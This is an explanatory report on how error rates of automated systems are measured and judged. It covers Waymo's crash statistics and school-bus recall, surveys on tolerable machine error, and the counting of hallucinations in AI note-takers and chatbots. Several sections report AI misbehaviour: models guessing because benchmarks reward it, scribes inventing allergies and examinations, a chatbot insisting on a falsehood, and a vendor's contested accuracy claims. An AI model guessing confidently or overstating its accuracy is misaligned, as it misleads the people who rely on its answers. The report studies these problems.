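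Waymo's published injury crash rate also counts miles driven without a passenger. If those were half the total, dividing the same number of crashes by only the miles with passengers would double the rate to 1.34 per million. That would still be 64 per cent below the human benchmark. But when empty miles count, a company could lower its rate just by sending empty cars around quiet streets.

A more basic objection is that the average driver is a poor benchmark. Streetsblog USA called the human safety bar "way too low". The average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone, whereas the British and UN standards refer to careful or competent drivers.

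Waymo says its comparison has a different purpose, which is to measure how its cars affect the present level of safety. It also points out that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers are not publicly available either, so the comparison recommended by the European guidance is hard to make in America. As a partial substitute, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90 per cent fewer than recent models, which tend to have better safety equipment.

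Waymo would probably also pass if it were compared with careful drivers instead of the average driver. If careful drivers drive 90 per cent of the miles and have half of the injury crashes, their injury crash rate is 56 per cent of the average. Waymo's is 18 per cent of the average, which is about 68 per cent below theirs. A car that was only 20 per cent safer than the average driver would pass against the average but fail against careful drivers.

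### The stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 a media report described a driverless Waymo that drove past a bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. That mileage strengthens the company's case on crashes, but it also led the agency to reason that other incidents of the same kind were likely.

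More cases soon emerged. Austin's school district documented 19 and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA wrote to ask the company whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed one in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus could drive on before the bus turned off its lights or folded away its stop sign. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received new software.

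The problem continued after the software update. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a route for children with special needs. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

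Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that Waymo has defended itself partly with its overall safety record. That record is almost no evidence of how often its cars pass stopped school buses, because passing one enters the crash statistics only if the car hits someone. The relevant error rate is the share of stopped school buses that the cars illegally passed. Austin's schools had counted 20 incidents by January, which look negligible beside the 21 million miles that Waymo had driven in the city by June. But if the cars met 2,000 stopped buses, they broke the law at 1 per cent of them.

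Waymo also says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a citation requires someone to notice the offence, and the period includes the summer holidays. Waymo could test its cars directly by checking its own recordings, which would be far easier than counting deaths. If it found that its cars had handled 3,000 consecutive stopped buses correctly, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000.

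Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues that people should judge driverless cars on consistent data from millions of miles, not on a single viral video. That is sound advice about isolated crashes, but the school bus incidents recurred because of a fault in software that thousands of cars shared. A fine may correct one person who drives past a bus, but a software fault may make every car with that software do the same thing in the same situation, and the company can repair them all at once. Britain's HSE likewise acted against landlords who skipped gas safety checks, despite the low average risk.

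NHTSA has handled other Waymo faults in the same way. One recall was for cars that could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, and another was for cars that could enter closed motorway construction zones at speed. Waymo tightened its weather limits for the first fault and restricted motorway driving for the second while it worked on permanent repairs.

Narrow restrictions suit a car that is safer than human drivers overall but has one dangerous fault. If regulators took all of Waymo's cars off the road and people drove the same trips, there would be about three more injury crashes per million miles, according to Waymo's benchmark. Keeping the cars off school routes for a few hours a day while engineers fixed the fault, as Austin's schools requested, would give up much less of that safety benefit.

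## What error rates the public will accept from machines

The UN's new rules require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent human. The public tends to ask for more. In surveys in China and South Korea, people in effect wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, and staff at a Danish hospital would tolerate only about 60 per cent as many mistakes from AI as from colleagues. Before a regulator adopts such figures, it needs to know whether respondents meant their answers and whether there is a good reason to hold machines to a stricter standard.

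### Watching what people do, or asking them

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer tolerable risk from accident statistics, a method known as revealed preferences. He assumed that society had already settled on an acceptable balance between the dangers and benefits of familiar technologies, so past death rates would show what people will accept. His results suggested that people accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electric power.

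Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and called any such ratio speculative. The curve for imposed risks had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily. When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves for chosen and imposed risks, the curves crossed, so no single ratio separated them. Starr's estimates of benefit also depended heavily on his choice of method. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave at most $100. Accident records show the risks people ran, which may differ from the risks they thought they were running.

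In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues used the alternative method, expressed preferences, which means asking people directly. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands judged 30 activities and technologies. In half of their judgements, they said the activity should be safer, which casts doubt on a method that treats existing risks as accepted. Two factors largely explained how risky an activity seemed. One was dread, a gut fear of catastrophic or fatal harm. The other was unfamiliarity, which tended to occur with having no choice about the risk.

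In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online. Participants who thought an activity was too risky were asked how many times safer it would need to be. For motor vehicles, the average answer was about eight times safer among those who had rated each activity's risks first, and about five times safer among those who had rated its benefits first.

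Dread still explained much of the perceived risk, and lack of choice and control now contributed more to it. But it did not reliably predict how much safety people demanded. Participants dreaded nuclear power most, yet wanted it to be only about two and a half times safer. They rated handguns the riskiest item on the list and, on average, wanted almost no change. The 1978 participants had accepted somewhat more risk from more beneficial activities, but that pattern did not reappear.

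### Four to five times as safe as a human driver

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China which death rates they would accept, rather than how many times safer than human drivers the vehicles should be. Each person judged either human driving or self-driving. They read statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes" and chose an answer from "never accept" to "fully accept". The death rates ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, put similar questions to 549 people in South Korea.

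For each group, the researchers plotted the share of people who accepted a risk against its frequency, then compared the frequencies at which equal shares accepted human driving and self-driving. On average, for equal acceptance, self-driving had to be 4.7 times as safe as human driving in China and 5.5 times as safe in South Korea when the risk was death. When the risk was injury, it had to be 2.4 and 4.0 times as safe. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes, which makes its cars between five and six times as safe as average drivers, would meet both injury thresholds.

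| Deaths per 100,000 people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half of respondents accept this from human drivers | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Half of respondents accept this from self-driving cars | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Actual road deaths | 8.5 | 18.8 |

The ratios are less precise than they look, because acceptance changes slowly as risk rises, so a small difference in acceptance corresponds to a large difference in risk. Suppose acceptance falls by 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in risk, and is 10 points lower for self-driving than for human driving at any given risk. A self-driving car would then have to be 10^(10/15), or about 4.6, times as safe to be accepted equally. If the gap were 5 points, it would have to be only about 2.2 times as safe.

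A later experiment gave the multiple some support. Korean students rated the acceptability of a taxi ride's risk at 4.6 out of 10 with an average human driver and 4.0 with an equally safe self-driving car. Another group, told that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, rated it 4.6. The researchers did not test a car two or three times as safe, which might have scored as well.

### Why people who think they drive well ask for more

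In the first of three studies in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked 1,745 Americans how much more safely than the average human a ride-hailing car would have to drive before they would get in. Participants answered using a slider, half of them for a self-driving car and half for a human driver. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than average.

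Participants also estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 per cent. This is possible, since a few terrible drivers could cause most accidents, which would make the majority safer than the mean. The second study ruled out this explanation by asking 896 people what share of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76 per cent, although only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver.

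In both studies, people who rated their own driving more highly wanted the self-driving car to be safer. This makes sense for drivers who really are careful, because someone with half the average accident rate who switched to a car 10 per cent safer than average would raise their own risk by 80 per cent (0.9/0.5 = 1.8). It makes less sense for ride-hailing passengers, who would often otherwise be driven by a stranger.

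The third study tested whether people demand such safe self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving. Shariff and colleagues told about half of the 1,925 participants that people tend to overrate themselves. Those participants rated themselves about 12 percentile points lower than the others did. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but not significantly less from self-driving cars. Across the study, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent. Overrating oneself may therefore explain less of the demand than the first two studies suggested, and some people may simply give high answers on every scale.

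### What hospital staff and patients say

The Danish figures come from a much smaller and more casual survey. A Copenhagen hospital had begun using AI to grade knee arthritis on X-rays, and the software misclassified its first patient. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team polled colleagues at a morning conference in February 2022. The team first asked what rate of mistakes was acceptable from the radiologists and radiographers who assess knee X-rays for arthritis, and then asked the same about AI models.

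The 44 people included in the analysis, among them secretaries and administrators, accepted an average error rate of 11.3 per cent from humans and 6.8 per cent from AI. The researchers excluded one outlier, who would accept 30 per cent from humans and 80 per cent from AI. Including that person narrows the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their answer about AI.

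In earlier tests against experts, human readers made errors on 10 to 14 per cent of such X-rays, and this software made errors on 13 per cent. A limit of 6.8 per cent would therefore have ruled out both the software and the human readers it was meant to relieve.

Other clinicians also hold AI to a high standard. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* found that 64 per cent wanted AI to outperform the average specialist at screening, and 80 per cent wanted this when it advised on diagnosis. If the aim is to prevent harm, it is odd that more wanted this for diagnostic advice, because a doctor can still catch the AI's mistakes. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* found that 30 per cent of Australian dermatologists said AI must match the best-performing dermatologist.

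By contrast, patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, cared far more about the error rate and the presence of a second checker than about whether a human or AI made retreatment decisions. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* reports this finding from a study in which patients ranked combinations of features instead of judging AI by itself. Some of the double standard may therefore come from survey questions that invite people to compare humans with machines.

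### Chatbots and the kind of mistake

Recent surveys about chatbots and similar tools have asked about trust and accuracy, but not what maximum error rate people would accept. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 63 per cent used it. About three-quarters of those asked about checking said they checked its output at least some of the time. People who check can tolerate a higher error rate if checking is quick and catches the mistakes.

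Tolerance also depends on the use. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports a September 2024 survey that asked 170 people how important it was that their AI tools were accurate. At work, 24 per cent called accuracy "extremely important", compared with 9 per cent in private life. The survey did not define "accurate", so two people who gave the same answer may have had very different error rates in mind.

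The type of error also matters, so people can react very differently to two systems with the same error rate. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) were more willing to return to a chatbot after a factual error than after a biased answer or a hallucination (something the chatbot had made up). In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people gave an average rating of 95 to software that spotted everyone on the track. The rating fell to 66 when the software missed people in understandable circumstances and to 53 when the misses seemed inexplicable. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people thought a model was less accurate if it failed on easy tasks. This is a sensible inference, because a system that fails on easy cases may fail anywhere.

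### Is a stricter standard irrational?

It can be rational to accept a person but reject a machine that causes the same harm on average, because copies of one program make the same mistakes. Women interviewed in Sweden for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were far more forgiving of radiologists than of AI, mostly because they felt that to err is human. Two of them gave the better reason that a radiologist who has a bad day misses a few cancers, whereas a systematic fault in software could be catastrophic.

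If radiologists each miss one tumour in ten and a different one reads a patient's scan each year, three in a row will miss the same tumour only once in 1,000 cases, provided their misses are independent. Software with the same miss rate may miss the same tumours every year if it can't recognise their type. The FDA tolerated some misses by IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, partly because a later screening might catch them. That can happen only if the software does not repeat its mistake.

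Unclear blame is a weaker reason to demand lower error rates from machines. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* explains that a failure can come from bad training data, use on cases unlike those data, or a misreading of the output. An injured patient may not know whether to pursue the developer, the hospital or the surgeon. A lower error rate would mean fewer such patients, but it would not help the rest get compensation, as clear liability rules would.

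People also object to risks that others impose on them, and regulators take this objection into account. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets a limit on the risk of death that is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. But pedestrians have no more choice about human drivers than about automated ones, so the objection is a reason to protect them from both.

Doubt about the claimed error rate is a better justification. Liu and colleagues told participants in their experiments that the self-driving car was as safe as the average driver, but participants still trusted it less. Statistically, this lower trust accounted for more of their lower acceptance of the risk than greater fear did. A new system with a short record may have a true error rate several times the estimate, so it's prudent to demand a margin. That margin should shrink as evidence accumulates.

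The argument against a stricter standard is that it delays cars that would save lives. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018. A rule requiring automated cars to be five times as safe as human drivers would keep out a car that is three times as safe. If such cars could replace all human driving, each year of delay would result in about 25,000 avoidable deaths. Real fleets grow slowly, so the actual number would be much lower at first.

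In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated that allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, instead of waiting for 75 or 90 per cent, could save more than half a million lives over 30 years in some scenarios. Most of that saving has to come from the cars improving faster once they are in use, because cars that stayed 10 per cent safer would save only about 3,700 lives a year, or 111,000 over 30 years, even if they replaced every human driver at once.

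Liu and colleagues reply that early crashes could turn people against the technology and delay it further. This gives regulators a reason to consider public opinion even when it is mistaken, as it sometimes is. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of not working over one with a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm. That choice leaves them worse off unless the harm from the vaccine is about a hundred times worse than going unprotected.

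A stricter standard is therefore reasonable for a system that repeats its errors on the same people or has a short record, but hard to defend for one with a long record of doing less harm than the people it would replace. Neither argument justifies the specific figure of four or five.

### Do stated limits predict use?

Half of the Chinese respondents would accept human driving only if it killed about one-ninetieth as many people as it does now. For the Korean respondents, the figure was about one-eighth. Yet driving is common in both countries. Part of the reason for this mismatch may be that the risks are so small. *Risk within reason* observes that people struggle to tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, and that even scientists may not appreciate the difference. People who can't distinguish these risks can't give a reliable limit in either range.

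Experience can also make people less tolerant of errors than they expected. Before an NHS service introduced software to prioritise chest X-rays, radiologists and radiographers predicted that they would accept some false alarms, which they preferred to missed cancers. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* found that few thought the number of false alarms acceptable once they had used the software.

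British family doctors who use AI to write up consultations seem relatively relaxed about its errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44 per cent of 141 users said they found errors in 10 to 30 per cent of the documentation. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant, and half were slightly concerned about legal risk. Unlike passengers in a self-driving car, these doctors can correct the AI's mistakes before relying on its output.

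However, continued use does not prove consent. A doctor may keep a flawed note-taker because the alternative is an hour of typing, and a commuter may drive because there is no bus. Under Starr's method, both would count as satisfied. Surveys can at least record their dissatisfaction and identify the errors people mind most. To find out how many errors people will accept, researchers would have to let them use a system with a known error rate, show them its mistakes and offer a workable alternative.

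## False statements by AI systems

Researchers have to know how many errors a system makes before they can find out what error rate people will accept. Misstatements, the false or unsupported statements by AI systems that are often called hallucinations, are hard to count in free text. A SNAP reviewer can compare a payment with the correct amount, but someone checking an AI-written medical note has to judge dozens of statements, some wrong, some arguable and some too trivial to matter.

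### What counts as one error

A system's error count can depend on whether false or unsupported statements are counted. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, but mentions a common alternative definition, a statement with no basis in the training data or the user's prompt. Suppose a program summarizing a recorded medical visit writes "a 32-year-old woman" when nobody on the recording mentioned the patient's sex. The word "woman" is unsupported, but it is false only if the patient is a man.

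True statements can also mislead. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got their facts right but failed on context and judgement in ways that subtly legitimised conspiracy theories. Checking each sentence separately could miss this problem.

The choice of unit can change the figure twentyfold. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, cite a study in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written medical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47 per cent of them. If a note has 25 sentences and errors fall on them at random, the share of notes with at least one error is

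1 − 0.9853²⁵ ≈ 31%.

For the same notes, a supplier could advertise the 1.5 per cent error rate per sentence and a critic could quote the 31 per cent rate per note. At 50 sentences a note, the per-note rate rises to 52 per cent, so a limit per document favours short documents. Real errors tend to cluster in bad notes, which would lower both per-note rates. Short notes also risk leaving things out, and the same doctors found omissions affecting 3.45 per cent of the sentences in the transcripts. A limit on false statements alone would let a program improve its score by omitting more.

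### A census of three AI note-takers

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft a note for the doctor to sign. In June and August 2026, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial products and collected 565 notes. Some of the consultations, none of which involved a real patient, were recordings of British doctors with actors, others came from an American research collection, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves.

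An AI model checked every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to pass on to two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. These had instructions to reject any alleged error if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 alleged errors. Many were duplicates, so the number of distinct errors was between about 265 and 529, depending on what counts as a repeat. They affected 177 notes, or 31 per cent.

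Two products falsely recorded that physical examinations had taken place during telephone calls. One note listed a blood-pressure drug instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Where a patient's name was inaudible, one product inserted "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

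Fox and colleagues then changed the reviewer for a sample of 115 notes with 1,295 alleged errors. In one version, they kept the Anthropic model and the evidence the same but told the model to uphold an alleged error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Reviewer | Alleged errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model, told to reject where defensible | 9% | 28% |
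| OpenAI model, same instruction | 18% | 55% |
| Both models, with a third to break ties | 10% | 28% |
| Anthropic model, told to uphold anything worth correcting | 79% | 97% |

A regulator that allowed errors in 30 per cent of notes would pass these products if it relied on the first reviewer and fail them if it relied on the second, although both reviewers had the same instruction. The fourth reviewer would find errors in nearly every note.

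Doctors' reviews do not settle which count is right. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 surviving errors, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But the researchers had mixed in 13 alleged errors that the panel had considered important but rejected, and the two doctors judged all of those genuine too. Either the panel was too lenient with the note-takers, or doctors asked to check an alleged error tend to accept it. In other research that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians agreed only modestly on which flagged errors were real.

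Severity scales have the same difficulty. Under a written clinical rubric, 476 of the 617 graded errors were "critical", meaning that they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. The team's physician regraded 20 of the errors and rated four as more serious than their original grades. The test conditions also affected the error rate, because the products had no patient records, which in a real clinic might have supplied the names and dates they invented. Excluding invented identities and dates reduces the share of notes with errors from 31 to 25 per cent.

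A comparative standard would avoid some of these problems, since the same reviewer could read notes by people and by software. In one such study, by a company that sells note-taking software, reviewers found hallucinations in 31 per cent of AI notes and 20 per cent of doctors' notes. But comparisons also depend on the reviewer. The share of alleged errors that the panel upheld was about 4.5 times as large for the worst product as for the best under the strict instruction, but only 1.2 times as large under the lenient one, which also reversed the ranking of the two worse products.

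### Why language models guess

A human note-taker who could not hear a patient's name would probably leave it blank. Kalai and colleagues explain why language models so often make up an answer instead. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Some false statements originate in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. Kalai and colleagues proved that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The proof assumes that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, as the usual training method encourages. Misstatements are not inevitable, because a program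 with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but developers compete on benchmarks, which are standard tests for models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

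Suppose two models can each reliably answer 700 of 1,000 questions. On the other 300, one model responds "I don't know," while the other guesses and is right a fifth of the time.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if mistakes cost nothing | Score if each mistake costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 760 | 240 | 0 | 760 | 40 |
| Admits ignorance | 700 | 0 | 300 | 700 | 700 |

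The usual scoring ranks the model with 240 false answers above the one with none. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. This is the cost rule again, with the examiner choosing the price of an error. A threshold of 50 per cent gives a penalty of 1 point, 75 per cent gives 3, and 90 per cent gives 9.

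Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does in use, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical because the harm depends on the task and the user. They suggest stating the threshold in each question, so that even an arbitrary threshold is fair. An auditor could then repeat the exam at several thresholds and check whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty for mistakes rises. The method works less well for long answers because it treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is wrong throughout.

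"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a paper by four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, attributes much of language models' tendency to make false statements to benchmarks used across the industry. A developer can still penalise wrong guesses in its own training, however the benchmarks are scored. But the paper is right that a score that counts only correct answers can make a less truthful model look better.

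Refusals make a numerical limit harder to write, much as "inconclusive" answers do for firearms examiners. If a model gives 600 right answers, 100 wrong ones and 300 refusals, its error rate is 10 per cent of all questions, 14 per cent of the questions it answered, or 40 per cent if refusals count as failures. A model that refuses every question would never breach a limit on false answers alone, so a workable rule would also need to set a minimum share of questions answered.

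### How often chatbots are wrong about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest tests of AI answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common news questions. They rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025.

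| What counts as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Significant problem with sources | 31% |
| Significant inaccuracy, including in quotations | 20% |
| Significant lack of context | 14% |

The 45 per cent figure, which attracted the most attention, includes correct answers that cited no source, so it is not the share of answers that were false. The 20 per cent figure comes closest to a misstatement rate, although some unsupported claims appear only in the row for sources. Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the other three assistants.

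The rate of significant issues depended almost as much on the question as on the assistant. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48 per cent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A tester could produce almost any rate between those two by changing the mix of questions.

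The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because they compete with AI assistants for readers and want regulators to act. But their journalists know the stories well, and they acknowledge in the report that the assistants have improved. Between the BBC's first round, published in February 2025, and its later results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 per cent. Refusals fell over the same period, from 3 per cent of questions in the BBC's first round to 0.5 per cent in the international study. The EBU left refusals out of its error rates, so an assistant could have lowered its error rate by declining questions it was likely to get wrong.

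The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still relying on the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures describe products that are now more than a year out of date.

Newer tests have had more mixed results. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026). The same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation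 about fake images and false claims, in some cases after it had published a correction.

Full Fact also asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the core misinformation behind the most sensitive topics. But some answers presented old information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Answers to the same question sometimes changed from day to day, so a test on a single day could have missed an error.

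### Right once or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers released in November 2026, measures this kind of inconsistency. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups, each with one original and three close variants.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on groups of related questions. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, and given four tries they could solve at least one question in every group. But they were right consistently, across repeated tries and related questions, in an average of only 85.8 per cent of groups. In about one group in seven, they had the necessary ability but did not use it reliably. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4 per cent, according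 to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Most of the drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four questions in a row right 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴) and completes a task with 20 such steps without error 54 per cent of the time (0.97²⁰). The single-try rate is a reasonable guide for someone who asks one question and checks the answer, but a company that lets a model work through a long task unattended needs the rate for the whole task.

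The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. This made the exam harder than a random set of simple questions, so these percentages are not error rates for easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so the results apply less to a chatbot that handles only text.

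### Pieces Technologies and the rate of 1 in 100,000

In 2024 the Texas attorney general challenged the error rates advertised by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000 (the same figure), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product and gave the company patient data in real time.

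The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. His office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. It announced a settlement on 18 September 2024, about a week after Pieces announced $25 million in new funding, some of it from hospital groups.

The agreement imposed no fine and no maximum error rate. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* sets out what Pieces had to do:

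- For five years, whenever it advertises a measure of its AI's output, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.
- It may not mislead customers about the accuracy of its products, its testing methods or the definitions behind its figures, or hide its financial ties to people who endorse them.
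- It must tell customers about known or potential harmful uses, the limitations of the products, and the types of data and models used in training.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. In a statement quoted in *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* (Becker's Hospital Review), it said that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which concerned only how the company reported hallucination rates and mentioned no safety problem. It added that there was no industry-wide scale for the severity of hallucinations in summaries of hospital care.

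The company had a point about the missing scale, which makes it hard for a state to prove such a rate wrong. But without a scale, a hospital reading the advertisement also could not know what "severe" covered. The census of note-takers suggests how much that matters. The duty to publish definitions and methods addresses this problem, and would have been useful even if the advertised rate was correct.

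To support the rate, Pieces would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error, according to the rule of three (3/300,000 = 1/100,000). If a doctor needs five minutes to check each summary against the patient's record, the checking would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. One severe error among the 300,000 would raise the upper confidence bound to roughly 1 in 63,000, which is too high to support the claim.

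The reviewers would also have to be extremely reliable. If they noticed only half of the severe errors, Pieces would need 600,000 clean summaries. If they wrongly flagged one good summary in 1,000, they would raise 300 false alarms in 300,000 summaries, and someone would have to correctly dismiss each one. Pieces said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, which is enough for such a test. At the advertised rate, up to 54 of those would have contained a severe error.

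### What the law requires

No court or regulator appears to have set a maximum rate of false statements for AI systems that write free text, and the EU's AI Act gives no figure either. Courts have mostly asked whether the provider took reasonable care and whether anyone suffered harm.

*Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Cai) describes a Chinese case in which a chatbot gave a student false information about a university campus. When the student corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The student sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. The court held that an AI is not a legal person, so the promise did not bind the company. It also classed the chatbot as a service, whose provider is liable only if at fault, rather than as a product, which is subject to strict liability. The company had warned users about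 the chatbot's limitations and taken steps against hallucinations, and the student had shown no actual harm.

An American court reached a similar result in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely said the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Riehl had seen warnings about errors and quickly realised the claim was untrue, and partly because Walters had suffered no damage. The judge also rejected the argument that releasing a system known to make things up is negligent in itself.

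Under this approach, a provider can make many errors without being liable if it takes precautions and the errors cause no provable harm. A measured error rate could help show whether the precautions were reasonable, but neither court required one.

German courts can order someone to stop repeating a false statement without finding them at fault. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary order of this kind against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had stated that taxpayers' money funded the campaign group Campact. Such an order does not depend on how often the chatbot is wrong.

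European data protection law also covers individual statements, but only those about identifiable people. The accuracy principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The principle sets no permitted error rate. It resembles the US rules on credit files, which require reasonable procedures and give people a right to have mistakes corrected.

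European regulators give less weight to user warnings than the courts in Hangzhou and Georgia did. In May 2024, a taskforce of national data protection authorities said that warning users about ChatGPT's unreliability was helpful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

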